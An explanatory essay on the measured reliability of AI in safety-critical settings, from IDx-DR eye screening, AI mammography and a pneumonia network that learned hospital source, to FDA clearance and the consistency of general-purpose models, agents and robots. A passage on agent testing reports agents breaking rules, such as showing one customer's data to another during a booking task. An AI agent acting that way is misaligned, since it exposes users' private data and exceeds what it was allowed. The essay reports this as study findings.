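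Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took pictures of the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers graded these, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

Of the 819 people with both a grade and a result from IDx-DR, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them.

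| Measure | Target set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom it detects) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom it clears) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR's measured sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity may be below the target. To pass its formal test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and it did. It would still have passed if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete expert grade, which would have lowered the measured sensitivity to 80.7%.

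An almost identical version had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory collection of images, so the miss rate roughly quadrupled in the trial, from 3% to 13%. Part of the reason is that experts in the laboratory study graded the same pictures that the software saw. In the trial, the reference pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina, so damage outside the software's view counted as a miss. The clinic staff's pictures were also worse than professional ones.

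A safety function that failed on 13% of demands would not meet even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which allows at most 10%. That failure rate is acceptable here because the alternatives are poor. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard, and many patients get no examination. The disease also usually advances slowly enough for a yearly test to catch some cases that the previous test missed. IDx-DR detected the disease in all 16 people who had the most advanced form.

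This tolerance makes the trial feasible. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 people with the disease and no misses, so they would have had to enroll some 12,500 people instead of 900.

### IDx-DR after the trial

The manufacturer, which now sells the system as LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Unusually, the manufacturer also accepts legal liability for the system's diagnoses.

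Several hospitals have since checked its results against those of specialists. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser et al., 2024) covered 1,350 patients in Lausanne. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona et al., 2024) used images from 758 patients at Polish clinics.

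| | More than mild disease detected | False alarms among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| US trial | 173 of 198 | 9% |
| Lausanne | 4 of 4 | 9% |
| Poland | 141 of 142 | 31% |

In Lausanne, the system missed no cases, and Riotto and colleagues conclude that clinicians can fully trust its negative results. But only four patients had more than mild disease, too few to support that conclusion for disease at that level. A system that misses 13% of such cases would still detect all four 57% of the time.

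The false alarm rate in Lausanne was about the same as in the trial, but a much smaller share of the alarms were correct. In the trial, 73% of the people the network flagged had the disease. In Lausanne, it flagged 102 people, and only four had more than mild disease. The network performed as before, but the operational profile had changed because the hospital was screening patients whose earlier examination had found nothing.

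The Polish result is harder to explain this way, since false alarms were three times as common as in the trial. RetCAD, a competing product, gave false alarms for only 5% of the same patients but missed 15 of the 142 cases. The choice of grading standard can affect the results as much as the choice of clinic. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another.

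At a German diabetes hospital, the main problem with the AI system IDx-DR was that many patients got no result. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that only 63% of 875 patients received a result. For the rest, staff couldn't photograph the retina or the software rejected the images. When the software did give a result, it rated diabetic retinopathy as more severe than the specialists did in 41% of patients and as less severe in 5%.

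Much of this lies outside the American intended use. The hospital included children and people with known retinal disease, and it did not allow retakes or pupil-widening drops. The US trial allowed both, and 35% of participants needed more than one attempt, so the difference in procedure may explain much of the gap. Rejecting a poor picture is safer than guessing, but the patients without a result averaged about 15 years older than the others, and patients with severe disease were among those staff most often failed to photograph.

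A correct result helps only if someone acts on it. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues judged the system reliable in 225 patients in New Orleans, but 30% of those with a positive result missed their appointment with the eye specialist. If a clinic detects 87% of cases and 30% of those patients miss their appointment, only 61% of people with the disease see a specialist. Getting every detected patient to the appointment would raise that share to 87%, more than the 70% that perfect detection alone would achieve.

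### The Swedish mammography trial

IDx-DR's trial measured whether the diagnosis was right, but not whether patients did better. A Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring patient outcomes. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways.

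In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Using the system cut their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

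The researchers then waited two years to see which women developed a cancer that screening had not found. These interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so their number is a good measure of what screening misses.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

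The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main purpose was to rule out that the new method was more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly did so. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years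 without AI. Finding them early may save lives, and most were small invasive tumours that had not yet spread to the lymph nodes. Some may never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it tested radiologists and a network together and gives little evidence of how the network would perform alone. Safety still depended partly on the network, because a mammogram showing cancer got one reader instead of two if the network gave it a low score. The trial shows that this division of work was about as safe as the old one and required much less labour.

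### A network that recognised the hospital

Both of those systems went through trials in real clinics. Most published results for medical networks come instead from test images that the developers set aside, often from the same hospitals as the training images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when such a network is used at another hospital. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

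A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from two sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, Indiana. AUC measures how well the network ranks images with pneumonia above those without.

The first figure was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1% of the NIH's, so an image's source helped predict the diagnosis. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily tell the two sources apart, and one that the team trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of these images.

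To check whether this was the cause, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the developers' own test images. When it was roughly ten times as common at one source, the network scored higher on the developers' images but not in Indiana. Like the network that relied on chest drains, this one had learned a misleading clue.

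The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Networks trained at a single source did not do significantly worse on the Indiana images. This was also a research network, not an approved product. But a developer who had pooled the two sources would have seen an excellent score and no sign that the network would do worse elsewhere.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

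A network can also be harder to use in clinics, where conditions are less controlled than in laboratories. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at eleven Thai clinics used Google's network for diabetic eye disease, which was built to reject poor images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the network rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought the image showed a healthy eye. At one clinic with a slow internet connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

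None of these were wrong diagnoses, and the network did well on the images it read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It detected 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and it raised no more false alarms. Rejected images are still a problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), the network rejected 20.9% of images from 45 sites as unreadable, while human graders rejected 13.1%.

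### Newer sites and drift

Results for other eye-screening systems vary widely in recent studies. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports that an AI camera in Liberia had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7%. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), a system called DAIRET detected only 59.5% of patients with any retinal disease, although that figure includes mild cases, which are harder to see and less urgent. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies that found good results on average, with a combined sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. That review counted only readable images, so a clinic can't assume it will match the average.

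Performance can also drift at a single site, even with the same network, because cameras, patients and staff change. In the German study, the software rejected 47% of one medical student's pictures on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, it rejected 19%.

Clinics notice when the system rejects a picture, but they could easily overlook a rise in missed disease because they send only patients with a positive result to a specialist. If IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 87% to 80% in a group of patients like the one in its trial, referrals would drop by only about 6%, and staff might attribute that to healthier patients. Specialists would have to keep checking a sample of the negative results to detect the change.

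### Clearance by similarity

The manufacturer of IDx-DR had to show that the device was safe and effective because no similar device existed. The FDA calls this route De Novo. The agency clears most AI devices through another route, 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It has to compare the two devices but usually doesn't have to run a trial on patients.

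Approving a new device because it is equivalent to an older one avoids repeating expensive studies for small improvements, and many of these devices only assist a doctor who also looks at the image. But the older device may not have been thoroughly tested either. Small losses could also add up. If each device detected two percentage points fewer cases than the one before and still counted as equivalent, after five such steps the newest device would detect ten percentage points fewer cases than the first.

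*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives the latest count of cleared devices, 78% of which are for radiology. It counts only three with evidence on how patients fared, which is a stricter test than accuracy. Others may still have had prospective trials that measured only accuracy, as IDx-DR's did.

Some evidence suggests that AI medical devices without clinical validation are more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found this association among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them were involved in 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial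 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found a similar association, though the size of the effect is very uncertain, and few of the devices left the market permanently.

Recall counts are a poor measure of reliability because a manufacturer can recall a device only after someone notices the fault. A network that misses one tumour in five might never prompt a complaint.

### Updating a cleared model

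Under the usual rules, a manufacturer that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness needs a new clearance. For networks that developers want to retrain often, the FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan. It finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and sets out:

- which changes it intends to make, such as retraining on pictures from a new camera
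- how it will collect data, retrain and test, and what score the new version must reach
- what could go wrong and how the tests would reveal it.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that passes the agreed tests without applying again. Changes outside the plan still need a new review. A competitor that claims equivalence has to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later one released under the plan, which limits how far small losses can build up through updates.

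The plan depends on its tests to catch a retrained version that performs worse. Equally accurate networks can fail on different images, so a retrained version could pass on overall sensitivity and still do worse than the previous version on one group of patients. A plan can guard against this by setting a minimum score for each known group.

An update to the system used in the Swedish mammography trial made it better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they had missed. The trial used version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%.

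## Are general-purpose AI models reliable enough for such roles?

The networks described so far each do one job, such as finding pedestrians or grading photographs of the retina. Developers now also propose using general-purpose models, such as large language models, for safety-critical work. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and can then attempt almost any task described in ordinary language. Most current ones also accept images.

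Developers do not have to train a general-purpose model for each new job. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. By its fifth attempt, the model had painted an impressive copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a car, a general-purpose model could use what it has learned about floods, parades and police hand signals. In a cockpit, it could look up an emergency procedure while the crew fly, and in a clinic, it could read a scan together with the patient's notes.

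The usual assessment methods don't apply directly to general-purpose models. A reliability figure applies to one operational profile, and a model that writes poems, fixes code and moves a robot has no profile until someone chooses a use for it. The draft aviation standard doesn't address this problem yet, because it covers only networks that learn from labelled examples.

The output also varies from run to run. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program that runs it normally picks among the likely ones at random. Developers can often turn this randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero. Even then, the answers may differ because small rounding differences sometimes change which word has the highest probability. These rounding differences can depend on how busy the server is.

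### Right once, right every time

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistent 18 models are on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, the team calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each (16 out of 16).

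| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen answers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged only 86% on the sixteen-answer test.

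GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on that test than it would have if its errors were independent. At 97.8% per try, sixteen independent tries would all succeed only 70% of the time. Astra did better because it mostly fails the same questions every time, so retrying barely helps. Four tries raised its score by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas four tries with independent errors would almost always include a correct answer. Taking a vote over several runs would leave nearly all its errors in place. GPT-6.2 Sol's errors are more random, so retries help it more.

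Failing one question hardly predicted failure on its close variants. Among the top twelve models, most groups of variants with any failure had only one troublesome question. Different models often failed the same one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all 18 made only 11 errors in 324 tries at the other three variants. A second company's model may therefore be a less reliable backup than its error rate suggests.

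The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, scoring 90.8% on one question from each group, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody checked whether the same people would be right sixteen times in a row.

But people and models find different things hard. In a larger set of candidate questions, the human testers did best on images. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, which is a serious weakness for a model that has to drive a car or read a scan. More reasoning time helped little with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its sixteen-answer score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on vision.

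### Measuring agents' reliability separately

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure agents' reliability separately from their capability. The Princeton team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were.

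One of their twelve measures gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is its probability of success. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks. The agents handled broken tools well, but some failed when the same instruction was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The agents' stated confidence moved closer to their success rates. On the assistant tasks, though, they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which a system must be able to do to hand difficult cases to a person.

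These scores differ from reliability in the engineering sense. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1 for consistency, and if an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. So the flat trend means that agents' remaining failures are still hard to predict, even if agents fail less often than they did two years ago. Designers can build a backup much more easily for a failure they can predict. The study predates the models in the table above, so newer agents may do better.

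According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, so testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the result. An agent might book the right flight after showing one customer's data to another. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules against such actions much less often than older ones. They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody checks it.

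### Robots on the production line and in simulation

A model's failures are easier to relate to safety targets when the model controls a machine's movements. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

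Google has not disclosed how many attempts the 96% success rate covers or how long the trial ran, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the robot failed once in 25 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 20%. If it failed 40 times in 1,000 attempts, the true rate would very likely be below 6%. The model's success also depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in laboratory tests it closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time. The previous model had never managed either task.

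Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice episodes per task, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability, since ten successes in ten attempts show with 95% confidence only that a model fails less than about 26% of the time.

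The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 give a rough comparison:

| Test or limit | Failures per attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | 39% |
| Upper limit for SIL 1 | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, metal brackets | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, one easy question | 2.2% |
| Upper limit for SIL 2 | 1% |
| Upper limit for SIL 4 | 0.01% |

These limits apply to dangerous failures of a safety function, while a robot that drops a bracket usually harms nobody. If it handles one part a minute with a 96% success rate, it fails 2.4 times an hour. To stay within the weakest limit, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the robot could endanger a worker in no more than one in 240,000 of those failures. The success rate doesn't show how many failures are dangerous. Factories instead protect workers with fences, force limits and protective stops, which work the same way whatever model controls the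 arm.

Language models are also slow to issue commands, which the essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes partly to slow reasoning and partly to internet delays. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finished one in ten and needed about 30 minutes for each success. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. This division of work also suits safety engineering, because the fast controller, or a simple check on it, can block a dangerous command.

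Robot skills are improving quickly. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, tracks the share of benchmark tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. That share grew from 25% to 43% in three months, after growing only eight percentage points in the whole previous year. But a system can meet that standard and still fail one time in five. Reducing that to one failure in 1,000 would require a 200-fold improvement, and most of these benchmarks have too few trials to detect a failure rate that low.

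### Does broad training help in rare situations?

The best argument for general-purpose models is that they may handle rare situations that a network trained for one task hardly ever sees. Recordings from a fleet of cars may not include anyone in a dinosaur costume, but the internet has plenty of pictures of people wearing them. A model trained on those pictures might recognise someone in a dinosaur costume as a person the first time one appears in front of a car.

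Broad training seems to help with degraded images. The larger, pre-trained network that D'Amour and colleagues tested performed far better on them, though its size may also have helped. In 2024, Waymo described EMMA, a research driving model it had built on Google's Gemini. EMMA turns camera images directly into a planned path. It achieved the best planning result at the time on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but it could process only a few frames at once, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computation. A benchmark result also averages over mostly ordinary driving, so it is only indirect evidence about rare events.

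A general-purpose model can recognise something correctly and still act on it wrongly. The driving models in the KITScenes research did not steer in line with their own reasoning, and robots have the same problem. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes four general models that beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, and lifted it properly only after someone told it to use the handles. Image noise and a partly covered lens lowered the scores of all four, and a car's camera has to deal with both within its operating limits.

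Broad training can even cause mistakes in unusual situations. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the team had changed. A driving model that made the same kind of mistake might treat a junction as ordinary and overlook a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

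Broad training plausibly makes driving models more reliable, and the evidence on images supports this, but nobody has shown how much it lowers the rate of dangerous failures on the road. To measure that, a company would have to compare otherwise similar cars with and without broad training over enough rare events. If a given kind of event happens once every ten million miles, the comparison would require a very large fleet.

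### An ODD for a model that can do anything

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work, for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model as such, because it has too many possible applications, each with its own hazards. Once developers have defined the operating conditions, they can list what could go wrong there and decide what protection the system needs.

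A hospital might want a language model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Its ODD might cover adult patients, drugs on the hospital's own list, and prescriptions written in English in the hospital's own software. The model may give only two answers, "no conflict found" or "ask a pharmacist". With these limits, it has an operational profile, and the hospital can test it like any other network. If it catches all of 3,000 representative prescriptions that contain a conflict, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. That result applies to the model together with its instructions and the software around it, but not to the same model's advice on doses.

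Khlaaf would be wary of that figure, having called it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures because software fails for systematic reasons that lie in its design. This is a fair objection to treating a model like a part that wears out. But the operational design domain (ODD) partly answers it, since a systematic fault still produces failures at a measurable rate when the inputs come from a stated use. A hospital needs both that rate and an analysis of what a missed conflict could do to the patient.

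Such limits are harder to enforce for a language model than for a pedestrian detector, because a detector can only draw boxes, while a language model will usually try to answer whatever it receives. Ordinary software therefore has to check that each prescription is for an adult and contains only listed drugs, and reject any reply other than the two allowed ones. Engineers can write and verify those checks because the conditions are explicit. "Ordinary city driving" is much harder to check this way, but a carmaker can keep its existing ODD and use a general model inside it, where the model's wider knowledge may help with scenes that the ODD permits but nobody listed.

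The hospital also has to make sure it keeps using the model it tested. Companies that offer models over the internet often replace them. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If that happened to the prescription checker, the software around it would keep running as before, but the 3,000 tests would have been run on a model the hospital was no longer using.
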